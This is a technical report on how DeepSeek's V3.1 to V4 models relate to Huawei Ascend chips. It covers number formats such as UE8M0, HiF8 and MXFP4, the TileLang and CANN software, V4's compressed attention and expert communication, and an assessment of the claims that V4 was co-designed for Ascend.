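UE8M0 originated outside China. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), from Microsoft, AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm, defined it as E8M0 in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, a standard for the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes standards for data-centre hardware. It describes a family of "microscaling" formats, including the 8-bit MXFP8 and the 4-bit MXFP4, in which every 32 numbers share one E8M0 scaling factor. Nvidia built these formats into its Blackwell generation of chips, whose matrix units apply the scaling factors directly.

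In its model card for V3.1, DeepSeek says it used UE8M0 for compatibility with microscaling formats, and doesn't mention Chinese chips. The card refers readers to DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library of matrix kernels. The investor news service Futu pointed out that DeepGEMM already supported UE8M0 and that DeepSeek had written it mainly for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek had also used powers of two for some scaling factors when it trained V3 on Nvidia H800s. According to the V3 technical report, this allowed DeepSeek to regroup activations into different blocks without rounding them a second time.

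V3.1 doesn't follow the standard exactly, because DeepSeek kept V3's larger blocks. But software can give four neighbouring blocks of 32 the same factor, and a chip with microscaling circuits can then multiply the published weights as they are. This was impossible with V3's factors, so either software had to do the scaling or someone had to convert all the weights again. V3.1 has the same architecture as V3, and DeepSeek built it by training the existing base model on another 839 billion tokens, mostly so that it could handle longer texts.

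Nvidia's experiments suggest that the coarse factors do little harm. Mishra and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, once in BF16 and once in simulated MXFP8. The two versions' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, differed by less than 0.5%. Multiplication on Blackwell is twice as fast in MXFP8 as in BF16.

This result depended on how they rounded the factors. If the largest value in a block is 3.9, the rule suggested in the 2023 standard gives a factor of 1/128. Dividing 3.9 by that factor gives 499, so the software cuts it to 448, the largest value FP8 can hold, and the stored value becomes 3.5. Mishra and colleagues always rounded the factor up, here to 1/64, which gives a stored value of 4.0. In their tests on a model with 843 million parameters, the standard's rule made training worse, and rounding up removed the problem.

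DeepSeek's comment may still be an honest account of its purpose. US export rules barred Blackwell chips from China, and the older Nvidia chips that Chinese labs had been able to buy have no microscaling circuits. DeepSeek would probably have had to rely on Chinese chips to use such circuits in its own data centres.

Few Chinese chips had FP8 circuits in August 2025. Futu wrote that most Chinese accelerators in mass production still relied on 16-bit floating point and INT8. Geopolitechs lists Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and 690 and the GPUs of Moore Threads, another Chinese company, as supporting FP8. Architects' Tech Alliance adds a chip from the start-up Enflame, but it also presents the Ascend 910B as a next-generation chip suited to FP8, although the 910B has no FP8 circuits. A chip can also support FP8 without supporting UE8M0, as the H800 does.

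In September, Xu (2025) announced in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's annual conference, that the Ascend 950 chips would support FP8, MXFP8 and MXFP4. The first card with a 950PR went on sale in March 2026, seven months after DeepSeek's comment.

Interconnected concluded from the comment that DeepSeek was now setting the direction for China's whole AI hardware industry, with chipmakers designing for its models instead of copying Nvidia. This is unlikely for the first generation of chips, because an accelerator takes years to design and manufacture, so Huawei must have settled the 950's main circuits well before August 2025. The 2023 standard is enough to explain why DeepSeek and Huawei chose the same format. It is more plausible that chipmakers influenced DeepSeek. Geopolitechs cites a Phoenix News report that nearly all of China's leading chipmakers were in talks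 with DeepSeek, which could have learned from them what their next chips would support.

By DeepSeek's own account, V3.1 therefore counts as co-design, but on a small scale. DeepSeek changed one property of a number format, and the change suits Blackwell as well as it suits any Chinese chip.

### Huawei's HiF8 and HiF4

Huawei had meanwhile been developing its own formats. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (2024) proposed an 8-bit format called HiF8 for both the forward and backward passes of training. Ordinary FP8 has a fixed split between exponent and mantissa bits, while HiF8 varies the split to represent numbers near 1 more precisely and cover a wider range of very large and very small ones.

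Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, a Huawei evaluation, set out the rule for choosing the number of mantissa bits:

| Size of the number | Mantissa bits |
|---|---|
| From 1/8 up to 16 | 3 |
| Beyond that, from 1/128 up to 256 | 2 |
| Beyond that, from 1/32,768 up to 65,536 | 1 |
| Anything smaller or larger | 0 |

HiF8 stores 3.1 as 3.0, just as V3.1's format does in the earlier example, but without a scaling factor. It is less exact with larger numbers, rounding 300 to 256, while FP8 without scaling rounds it to 288. The advantage is that software has less need to keep numbers within a narrow range. Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) describes HiF8's range as similar to that of 16-bit floating point. Xu went further and claimed a precision close to FP16's. This cannot be literally true, since FP16 has 10 mantissa bits and HiF8 has at most 3, though a model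 may lose little accuracy when engineers convert it to HiF8.

Huawei's 4-bit format, HiF4, uses three levels of scaling factors because a single factor per block is often too crude at 4 bits. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes how each block of 64 numbers shares one 8-bit factor, each group of eight has an extra bit that can double its values, and each group of four has another. HiF4 takes up 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. UE8M0 keeps scaling simple by allowing only powers of two, but Huawei's engineers gave the shared factor two mantissa bits so that it could fit the numbers more closely. It can be 1, 1.25, 1.5 or 1.75 times a power of two. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues report that the hierarchy prevents the collapse in accuracy that they saw with 4-bit integers.

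Chinese chips may therefore end up with competing formats. Xu said that the Ascend 950 would run HiF8 and MXFP8 at the same speed. He also planned HiF4 for the Ascend 960, which Huawei now expects to start selling in early 2027. Huawei has also given HiF8 to an industry consortium, hoping that others will adopt it. The international standard is the safer choice for a lab that publishes its weights, because the same file can run at full speed on chips from several makers. DeepSeek's choice of UE8M0 kept V3.1 usable on chips other than Ascend. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, extended low precision to 4-bit weights.

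### Huawei opens most of CANN

A suitable number format is of little use without fast kernels, which were hard to write because CANN was immature. On 5 August 2025, two weeks before V3.1 came out, Huawei promised to open CANN to outside developers. Xu linked the decision to DeepSeek, saying that after it published its models, customers brought Huawei many complaints and requests about Ascend. He also said Huawei could afford to give the software away because it planned to make its money from hardware.

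Huawei promised to publish the source code of most of CANN for the 910B and 910C by 31 December 2025. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, an intermediate language between programs and the chip's own commands, it promised open interfaces but not source code. Outsiders would be able to connect their own programming languages to the compiler. For later chips, Huawei promised to open the software when it launched the hardware.

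In September 2025 Huawei said it would publish all of CANN's kernels by the end of the month. Ascend C, its language for writing new kernels, and MindIE, its software for serving models, were to follow in December. Huawei also promised outside developers 1,500 petaflops of computing power a year, about as much as five CloudMatrix384 systems provide.

Ascend C is now on GitCode, a Chinese code-sharing site, where the Ascend documentation includes a guide to moving kernels from one generation of the chip architecture to the next. With open source code, a lab can find out why a kernel is slow and fix it. Someone still has to write the kernels for each chip, and DeepSeek's next release relied on a language meant to reduce that work.

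### How TileLang works

TileLang is an open-source language for writing kernels, named after tiles, the rectangular pieces into which a kernel divides large matrices. In *TileLang*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present it as a way to separate what a kernel computes from how a particular chip runs it. Most of them worked at Peking University, and others at Microsoft Research and Imperial College London.

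To multiply two matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, a programmer might write these steps in a form of Python:

1. Divide the result into 64 tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, which the chip can compute independently.
2. For each tile, reserve fast memory for a 128-by-32 piece of the first matrix and a 32-by-128 piece of the second, and reserve registers, the fastest memory of all, for a running total.
3. Copy in the next two pieces, multiply them and add the result to the total. Repeat this 32 times.
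4. Copy the finished tile to main memory.

The compiler works out the rest. It divides the numbers in a tile among the chip's threads, which are parallel strands of computation, and arranges them in memory so that the threads don't delay each other. It also arranges step 3 so that the chip fetches the next pieces while multiplying the current ones. The programmer can specify how many pieces to have in progress at once, and the compiler implements this differently on different chips. On Nvidia's A100, it inserts instructions that copy data in the background, while on the H100 it assigns some threads to copying and others to arithmetic.

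The choice of instruction can greatly affect how fast a chip runs a calculation. Wang and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's RTX 3090, which has three kinds of instruction for 8-bit multiplication, with speeds of about 18, 71 and 284 trillion operations per second. By default, TileLang leaves this choice to existing libraries for each make of chip.

On an Nvidia H100, about 70 lines of TileLang ran DeepSeek-V3's multi-head latent attention at up to 98% of the speed of FlashMLA, DeepSeek's hand-optimized kernel. On AMD's MI300X, TileLang reached 95% of the speed of AMD's own library. Wang and colleagues tested only Nvidia and AMD GPUs and left NPUs such as Huawei's to future work.

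Support for Ascend came in a separate version of the language, tile-ai's *TileLang-Ascend*, and some of its code is specific to Huawei's chips. A GPU kernel puts its tiles in one shared memory, but an Ascend kernel has to use several buffers, some for the Cube cores and others for the Vector cores. Even the official example in AscendNPU IR's *TileLang接入* ("Connecting TileLang"), a simple kernel that adds two lists of 4,096 numbers, names an Ascend buffer and uses an addition command that exists only for Huawei's NPUs, so it would not run on an Nvidia GPU without changes.

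Some of the automation also arrived later on Ascend. The project notes in *tilelang ascend dev* date automatic overlapping of work between Cube and Vector cores to 28 December 2025, and before then programmers had to arrange it themselves. TileLang gives engineers a common way to describe an algorithm. They can often reuse its overall structure, but they still have to adapt the memory use, tile sizes and some commands to each chip. Other Chinese chipmakers besides Huawei have also adapted TileLang to their chips. Moore Threads had its own version by April 2026, as *Moore Thread TileLang-MUSA Day-0 supports DeepSeek-V4 all new TileKernels* (2026) describes.

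### V3.2-Exp and same-day support

On 29 September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model whose main novelty was sparse attention. V3 reads the whole KV cache for every new token, while V3.2-Exp first picks out the earlier tokens that seem most relevant and reads the full entries only for those. Sparse attention needs much less computation on long texts, but existing kernels could not perform it.

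DeepSeek published kernels for the new attention in both TileLang and CUDA. A copy of the model card in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp AWQ* recommends the TileLang versions for readability and research. Nvidia users had faster kernels. In *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025), LMSYS thanks DeepSeek for the highly efficient kernels that SGLang had already adopted, and describes TileLang as useful for flexible development. At launch, the TileLang code was mainly a clear description of the algorithm. That is valuable to a chipmaker, whose engineers can follow the code step by step and check their own kernels against it.

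Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon had support for V3.2-Exp ready on release day, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*. A copy of the model card also lists ready-made SGLang packages for two generations of Ascend systems, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI350. DeepSeek's earlier models had reached Ascend mainly through ports made after their release. V3.2-Exp used a new kind of attention, so the chipmakers almost certainly received details of it in advance. But the announcements didn't include comparable speed measurements.

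UE8M0 brought no direct benefit on Ascend yet, since the 910B and 910C could not multiply FP8 numbers. A guide by Ascend-SACT's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* project starts from a BF16 copy of the weights and requires at least 32 of the 910B cards, the same number Huawei's guide specified for V3 in early 2025. SGLang later documented a version of V3.2 converted to 8-bit weights and activations, which takes 694 gigabytes and fits on 16 devices with 64 gigabytes each. Ascend users had to keep converting DeepSeek's FP8 models until they could get the 950PR.

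## April 2026: which design choices in DeepSeek-V4 fit Ascend

In late April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both support a context of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains the architecture and much of the software in detail, but it mentions Ascend only once, as one of two platforms on which DeepSeek tested a kernel.

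Some commentators still believe that DeepSeek designed V4 for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek has said little about this, so the main evidence is the model's features. A feature supports the claim if it reduces the effect of a limitation that Ascend chips have and Nvidia's don't.

### Compressed attention

Even with sparse attention, V3.2 stored a KV cache entry for every earlier token, and its indexer, the small network that selects the relevant tokens, still scored all of them. Both the memory for the cache and the computation for the indexer therefore grew with the length of the text. V4 reduces both by merging neighbouring tokens into shared entries.

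Most of its layers alternate between two methods. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges every 4 tokens:

1. The layer calculates lists of 512 numbers for each token, along with weights that determine how much the token will contribute to a merged entry.
2. It combines four neighbouring tokens, and the four before them, into one weighted average. Neighbouring entries therefore overlap, but the cache still gains only one entry for every four tokens.
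3. When the model generates a new token, the indexer compares the current position with a short key for each entry and gives the entry a score.
4. The attention calculation reads only the highest-scoring entries in full.

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves few enough entries for the model to attend to all of them, so HCA needs no indexer. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent tokens tend to be the most relevant.

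With a million tokens of context, the layers of V4-Pro compare as follows:

| | CSA layer | HCA layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens merged into one entry | 4 | 128 |
| Entries in the cache | 250,000 | about 7,800 |
| Entries read in full for each new token | 1,024 | all |

At a context length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its KV cache, even though it uses more parameters for each token. V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache. Much of the saving in computation comes from the indexer. V3.2 scored a million tokens in each of its 61 layers. V4-Pro scores 250,000 entries in about 30 layers, which is about an eighth as many scores in total, and computes them in 4-bit arithmetic.

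These settings also determine the size of the cache. Each entry serves as both key and value and takes 576 bytes. Of its 512 numbers, 64 encode position and take two bytes each, and the other 448 take one byte each. In CSA layers, the indexer's key adds 64 bytes per entry. Excluding scaling factors, a million tokens therefore take 160 megabytes in a CSA layer, 4.5 megabytes in an HCA layer, and about 5 gigabytes across the whole model. Shan and colleagues describe a 50-fold reduction in cache size, which matches DeepSeek's comparison with a common 16-bit attention design. The reduction is tenfold compared with V3.2.

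Compression may reduce accuracy. In a test of finding details in long texts, DeepSeek found that results were stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse beyond that, although V4-Pro still beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at a million. It's unclear how much of the decline is due to compression, because the report doesn't compare V4 with an uncompressed version.

A smaller cache eases limits on memory capacity and bandwidth, and a shorter list of entries to score saves arithmetic. Every accelerator has these limits. The 950DT has more memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed than Nvidia's H100, and the 950PR, whose memory is slower than the 950DT's, has roughly the same ratio as the H100.

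Compression suits Huawei's split between prefill and decode chips. The 950PR has to send each finished cache to a 950DT, and a 5-gigabyte cache takes a tenth as long to send as a 50-gigabyte one. But Nvidia's customers also separate the two stages, and Shan and colleagues tested V4 this way on Nvidia's GB200 racks within days of its release.

CSA's memory access suits the new Ascend chips better than the old ones. The entries it selects are scattered through the cache, and each is 576 bytes. To read one, the 910C must fetch two 512-byte blocks, or 1,024 bytes, while the 950 series fetches only 640 bytes in 128-byte blocks. When Xu announced the smaller blocks, he called them essential for scattered memory access. Huawei's change helps sparse models in general. There is no sign that DeepSeek also sized its entries for the chip, since 576 isn't a multiple of 128.

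DeepSeek's next model makes a special link between this attention design and Ascend even less likely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model that drops HCA, shares one cache between several layers and stores most of it in 4 bits. It needs 890 bytes of cache per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash. DeepSeek's stated reasons are the capacity of HBM and solid-state drives and the bandwidth between them, which concern anyone who serves long conversations. DeepSeek abandoned the ratio of 128 just as it was moving more of its service to Ascend, and it would probably have been slower to do so if the ratio had reflected some property of those chips.

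### Four-bit expert weights

V4 stores the weights of its routed experts in MXFP4, the 4-bit microscaling format. Each number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so before scaling the only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Rounding a finished model's weights to so few values can damage it, so DeepSeek used quantization-aware training, in which the model learns with its weights already rounded. It did this during post-training, the stage that turns the base model into a usable assistant.

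Suppose the full-precision copy of a weight is 0.0406 and its block has a scaling factor of 1/64. Dividing gives 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the model computes with 3/64, or about 0.0469. If that value is too high, training lowers the full-precision copy a little. The rounded weight stays at 3/64 until the copy falls below 0.0391, when it becomes 2/64. Small corrections accumulate until they are large enough to change the 4-bit value, and the other weights have time to adapt to the rounding.

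During training, DeepSeek converts the 4-bit weights to FP8 before multiplying. This loses nothing, because FP8 has more exponent and mantissa bits. The extra bits can also account for the different scaling factors of the small 4-bit blocks within one of DeepSeek's larger FP8 blocks, as long as those factors don't differ too much. DeepSeek checked that its weights met this condition, so it could keep its existing FP8 training software unchanged. When the model generates text, it uses the 4-bit weights directly.

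The saving in memory is large because the routed experts account for about 1.55 trillion of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, based on the published dimensions. With scaling factors, the whole model takes about 870 gigabytes, compared with 1,600 if all the weights were in FP8. It fits on seven 950DTs instead of 12, or on 11 H800s instead of 20, not counting the KV cache. Decoding is also faster. In a large batch, almost every expert has tokens to process, so a chip has to load nearly all its expert weights, and it now reads about half as many bytes to do so.

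The 4-bit weights in V4's experts don't speed up arithmetic yet, because V4 multiplies them by 8-bit activations. DeepSeek notes that existing hardware does this at the same peak speed as multiplying two 8-bit numbers, and that future hardware could in theory be a third more efficient. The Ascend 950 has a peak speed of 2 petaflops in MXFP4 and 1 petaflop in FP8, but the higher speed requires both numbers to be 4-bit, so V4's experts can't use it.

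DeepSeek stores, loads and multiplies both the queries and the keys of V4's indexer in FP4, so chips with FP4 circuits can speed up the indexer, which matters most for very long texts. DeepSeek also shortened the resulting scores from 32 bits to 16, which doubled the speed of picking the best entries while still finding 99.7% of those the 32-bit scores would have chosen.

MXFP4 helps on many chips because memory is scarce everywhere. Shan and colleagues name the switch from FP8 to MXFP4 experts as part of one of the two biggest improvements on AMD's MI355X. The format saves memory even on hardware that cannot multiply in it. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that four AMD MI250 cards, which have neither FP4 nor FP8 circuits, ran V4-Flash at 1,327 tokens per second for 64 simultaneous users.

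The number format is still one of the V4 features that Ascend more plausibly influenced. As with V3.1's scaling factors, DeepSeek could not buy the Nvidia chips that have circuits for the format, while Huawei's next chips would have them. But DeepSeek could also have chosen the format purely to save memory on the Nvidia chips it already had.

### Experts in waves

V4-Pro has 384 routed experts in each layer and sends each token to six of them. V3 limited each token to experts on four servers, a rule made for the H800, and V4 drops that limit. DeepSeek doesn't explain why, saying only that it redesigned how it divides up the work to keep training efficient.

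The change fits Ascend well, because the rule had brought V3 no benefit on CloudMatrix384. But the rule has no use inside a GB200 rack either, where all 72 GPUs share one fast network. Dropping it shows that DeepSeek was no longer fitting its router to the H800's network, but doesn't show which system DeepSeek had in mind instead.

Without the rule, data may travel to more servers, which makes hiding the delay more important. An MoE layer first sends tokens to their experts (dispatch), then does two rounds of matrix multiplication with an activation function between them, and finally returns the results (combine). In the simplest implementation, each step has to finish for all the experts before the next begins, so the arithmetic units are idle during dispatch and combine, and the network is unused during the computation.

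Earlier work had overlapped dispatch with the first multiplication and combine with the second, but all the experts still had to wait for each other between the two. DeepSeek's kernel divides the experts on each chip into small groups, called waves. The chip starts computing a wave as soon as its tokens have arrived. Meanwhile, it receives the tokens for the next wave and sends back the results of the previous one. A single kernel runs the whole process, so the chip doesn't have to stop and start a new program at every step.

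If a layer needs 10 units of time for communication and 11 for computation, doing one after the other takes 21. Overlapping them perfectly cuts the total to 11, making the layer 1.9 times as fast. DeepSeek calculated a theoretical speedup of 1.92 times for V4-Flash, from which Shan and colleagues infer that communication takes almost half the time without overlap.

DeepSeek tested the kernel on Nvidia GPUs and Ascend NPUs. The kernel was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong unfused implementations for general inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast where delay matters most, such as for agents that need quick answers. These ranges cover both platforms together, and DeepSeek doesn't specify which Ascend chip it used. It initially published only the CUDA version, called MegaMoE, in its DeepGEMM library.

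This test is the best evidence in the report that DeepSeek had prepared for Ascend. DeepSeek's engineers, or people they had worked with, had a demanding kernel running on Huawei's chips before the release. The kernel changes only the order of the work and would help with any MoE model, so the test isn't evidence about the model's architecture. AMD offers a fused MegaMoE layer for training on its GPUs, and Moore Threads has a version for up to eight chips in one server. Shan and colleagues report that Huawei had its own combined operators for communication and computation in CANN as early as 2024, and they found two of them in the launch-day version of V4 for the 950DT.

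### How much bandwidth do the experts need?

Communication can be hidden behind computation only if it takes no longer than the computation. Let *C* be a chip's peak computing speed and *B* the bandwidth of its connection to other chips. From this condition, DeepSeek derives a limit for hardware: *C/B* can be at most the ratio of computation to traffic for each token sent to one expert.

The token is a list of *h* numbers, and the expert turns it into a list of *d* numbers and back again. For this it uses three weight matrices, each with *h* × *d* weights. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the computation comes to 2 × 3 × *hd* = 6*hd* operations. On the way to the expert, the token takes one byte per number, and on the way back two, for a total of 3*h* bytes. Dividing one by the other gives

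C/B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

The length of the token cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the expert's inner width. V4-Pro's experts are 3,072 numbers wide, so a chip can hide the traffic if it performs no more than 6,144 operations in the time it takes to transfer one byte. V4-Flash's experts are 2,048 wide, which lowers the threshold to 4,096.

DeepSeek doesn't specify whether the bandwidth in the rule is one-way or the total for both directions. One-way bandwidth is the better choice, because each chip sends out its own tokens and receives tokens for the experts it holds. If the load is even, 3*h* bytes go in each direction for every token that an expert on the chip processes.

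The H800's bandwidths come from Zhao and colleagues, and the comparison by Zuo and colleagues implies a peak of about 1,980 teraflops in FP8. Xu announced 1 petaflop and 2 terabytes per second for the 950 series, or 1 terabyte each way, and described this bandwidth as 2.5 times the 910C's. The resulting ratios are:

| Chip and connection | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | One-way bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Operations per byte |
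|---|---|---|---|
| H800, InfiniBand between servers | 1,980 | 50 | 39,600 |
| H800, NVLink within a server | 1,980 | 200 | 9,900 |
| GB200, NVLink within a rack | 5,000 | 900 | 5,600 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,500 | 400 | 3,750 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The H800's ratio is above the threshold of 6,144 even within a server, though it would fall to 4,950 and pass if both directions were counted. The 950DT's ratio is well below the threshold. Huawei's figures for a server with eight of these chips give nearly the same result. The server provides 6.43 petaflops in FP8 and up to 13.4 terabytes per second in both directions combined, or 960 operations per byte each way.

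Suppose a V4-Pro expert has 100 tokens to process. At peak speed, a 950DT needs 13 microseconds for the computation and 2 for the traffic. An H800 needs only about 7 microseconds for the computation, but the traffic takes 11 over NVLink or 43 over InfiniBand, so its arithmetic units have to wait.

The H800 does better than this suggests, because the rule assumes that the arithmetic units always run at full speed. During decoding, an expert may receive only ten tokens. Their traffic takes about 4 microseconds over InfiniBand. Loading the expert's 35 megabytes of weights takes about 9 microseconds on a 950DT and slightly longer on an H800, so the traffic can finish while the weights load, even between servers. This may be why DeepSeek measured communication taking less time than computation.

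The rule is also a reason to doubt that DeepSeek chose the width of V4's experts for Ascend. A 950DT could hide the experts' traffic even if they were only about 500 numbers wide, a sixth of V4-Pro's width. DeepSeek writes that bandwidth beyond the threshold brings diminishing returns for the silicon it takes up, and by that standard the 950DT has far more than V4 needs. The closest match in the table is the GB200, which has enough bandwidth to hide the traffic of V4-Pro's experts but not V4-Flash's. DeepSeek could not legally buy that chip, so the match is almost certainly a coincidence, and other matches between a model and a chip could easily be coincidences too.

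### Many small operations

Other parts of V4 make it harder to run on Ascend. One is manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. In a conventional model, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers that passes through all the layers. V4 keeps four such lists and mixes them in every layer with a small table of weights. Earlier versions of this method often made training unstable, so DeepSeek forces every row and column of the table to add up to 1 by rescaling the rows and columns in turn 20 times.

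mHC is meant to make the model more capable. It doesn't ease any hardware limit, and it requires extra memory, extra communication and many small calculations that don't suit matrix units. On an Ascend chip, most of these calculations run on the Vector cores. DeepSeek puts the additional time at 6.7% of a stage in its training pipeline, even after optimization.

The architecture as a whole would have produced hundreds of small operators, but DeepSeek replaced most of them with fused kernels written in TileLang. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of further training V4 on the 910C, analyses a V4-Pro training step run without such fused kernels. The step took about 40 seconds and launched 206,503 kernels. In the Vector cores, moving data in and out of memory took 7.4 times as long as computing. The engineers rewrote many of these operations in Huawei's Ascend C so that intermediate results could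 stay on the chip.

Training is harder than inference in this respect, and DeepSeek would have had newer chips than the 910C in mind. Still, a lab designing its architecture around Ascend would probably have tried to avoid so much fragmented work.

### Requests to hardware makers

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* had included a list of wishes for future chips. *DeepSeek-V4* adds four proposals, which come from DeepSeek's work on the fused kernel:

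- Chipmakers should aim for a balance between computing speed and bandwidth, as in the rule above, rather than increase bandwidth without limit.
- Chips need more headroom in their power supply. The fused kernel keeps the arithmetic units, memory and network busy at the same time, and chips then slow themselves down to stay within their power limits.
- Signals between chips should arrive faster. At present each chip fetches the data it needs from the others. It would be more natural for the sender to deliver the data, but the sender then has to notify the receiver of many small deliveries, and each notification takes too long.
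- A simpler activation function should replace SwiGLU, the one between the two rounds of matrix multiplication. SwiGLU requires an exponential and a division, and the matrix units may have to wait for the result.

DeepSeek addresses these proposals to chipmakers in general. The first goes against Huawei's approach of linking many weaker chips with very fast connections. DeepSeek mentions GPUs by name in its request for faster signals.

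The last one is a proposal to change the model. An activation function that needs less compute could help on Ascend, where the Vector cores have to keep up with the Cube cores, and Xu listed stronger vector processing among the 950's main improvements. But V4 still uses SwiGLU, and DeepSeek only limited the range of its inputs to make training more stable.

One of DeepSeek's older requests matches a feature of the Ascend 950. Zhao and colleagues had asked for a separate processor for communication, and Shan and colleagues describe a dedicated engine on the 950 that moves data between chips and adds it up without occupying the computing cores. They note that Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium also have such an engine. DeepSeek published its first requests in December 2024, probably too late to affect the 950's main circuits.

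### The case for and against co-design

In a livestream a few hours after V4's release, Huawei described a "day zero" adaptation of the 950PR and 950DT to the new model, according to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. Huawei was claiming that its chips supported V4 at release, which is a more modest claim than co-design.

Shan and colleagues went further in June, writing that V4 was "co-designed in part for Huawei Ascend inference". Their explanation of the architecture gives this little support. They say the attention design was meant to shrink the KV cache and that MegaMoE hides communication, both of which would be useful on any chip. The Ascend adjustments they describe in most detail are changes Huawei made to its own software, CANN, to suit V4. For example, Huawei moved the planning of sparse attention from the host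 computer to small ARM processors on the chip, and ran independent operations in parallel on the Cube and Vector cores.

*The Co-Design*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter article from the weeks that followed, made the qualified claim absolute: V4 "wasn't ported to Huawei's chip. It was built for it." The article relies on a Chinese summary of SemiAnalysis's work and quotes the words "in part", but its conclusion leaves them out. It says Huawei's silicon shaped V4's attention, number format and expert communication from the design stage, but doesn't connect any of them to a specific property of the chip.

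The newsletter also quotes unnamed Huawei engineers as saying that the training side could not have happened without the Ascend 950 supernode. They can hardly have meant the main training run, because V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens before its release in April, and the 950DT, according to the newsletter, was still two months away from service on Huawei's cloud in June.

Three facts support the case that Ascend had some influence on the design. DeepSeek had the fused kernel working on Ascend by the time it published the report. V4 uses MXFP4, a number format that Huawei's next chips would support and Nvidia's chips in China did not. DeepSeek also dropped a routing rule it had made for the H800. DeepSeek could have known the relevant specifications in time, since Huawei published them in September 2025 and may have shared them privately earlier.

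But each of these choices also makes sense without Ascend, and a lab designing mainly for the 950 would probably have made at least some of the following choices differently. The experts don't use the 950's doubled speed in 4-bit arithmetic and are much wider than the chip's network requires. mHC adds work for the Vector cores, and DeepSeek kept an activation function that it believes takes too much computation.

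"In part" is therefore a fair description of the kernel work and possibly of the number format. For the architecture it is still a guess, and "built for it" goes well beyond the evidence. DeepSeek seems to have designed V4 to process very long texts efficiently on any hardware, and then made sure it was ready to run on Ascend. The stronger claim would need evidence such as DeepSeek describing a version of the attention mechanism that it rejected because it ran badly on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek gave that kind of explanation for V3 and the H800, but its V4 report contains no comparable example for Ascend.

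## April to August 2026: running DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend from launch day

DeepSeek released previews of V4-Pro and V4-Flash on 24 April 2026. Within hours, Huawei announced that its whole line of Ascend supernodes, systems that join many chips with one fast network, could run both models. According to *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* (Zhang, 2026), Huawei said that fused kernels and parallel streams of operations let the Ascend 950 handle long texts efficiently. Huawei also offered reference code for training V4 on the A3, the supernode built from 910C chips.

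Huawei published a tuning guide and benchmark figures the same day. Shan and colleagues add that DeepSeek has run part of its official API, the paid service for developers, on Huawei chips since launch. They offer no evidence for this, but if it is true, the software was good enough for paying customers from the start.

The chips were less ready than the software. A card with a cut-down 950PR had been on sale for about a month, and Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter. Chow and Chen report that DeepSeek warned V4 would have throughput problems until the second half of the year, when 950PR supernodes would "ship at scale". 杨 (2026) reports in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* that Huawei first exhibited a physical Ascend 950 supernode in July. It had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum Huawei had announced the year before.

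### Inside the Ascend 950

The 950 has two compute dies and two smaller dies for connections. Epoch AI estimates that each compute die is about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 for each of those in the 910C. Huawei probably shrank them because it now depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The smaller compute dies help explain why the 950 has a lower peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic than its predecessor.

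The full design has 36 subsystems, each with one Cube core and two Vector cores. In attention, a Cube core multiplies the query by the keys to get scores, Vector cores turn the scores into weights, and a Cube core uses the weights to combine the values. Each core loads its own program, and the two kinds can run independently, so a Cube core can start on the next block while the Vector cores finish the previous one.

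The cores still have to exchange results. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x* describes a chip with a direct path from the Cube core's output buffer to the Vector cores' buffer. In an older version of the architecture, the cores communicated through the chip's main memory, which is much slower. The guide doesn't name the 950, but the chip it describes has the same core ratio, number formats and 128-byte memory access.

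Two other parts handle work that would otherwise interrupt these cores. The first is the AI CPU, which has up to eight small ARM cores in four clusters. It makes decisions that depend on the data, such as how to divide a batch of conversations of different lengths. Without it, the chip would have to send these decisions to the server's main processor and wait for the results.

The other is the CCU, the engine that moves data between chips and adds it up. It shortens the path used on earlier Ascend chips, where a compute core had to send transfer requests to the AI CPU, which then instructed a separate copying engine.

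Huawei sells the design in two versions, and each comes in several grades. Lockwood lists these specifications from Huawei's white paper:

| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Prefill, recommendation systems | Decode, training |
| Cube cores | 32 or 28 | 36, 32 or 28 |
| Peak FP8 speed of the best grade (teraflops) | 919 | 1,034 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 or 112 | 144 or 96 |
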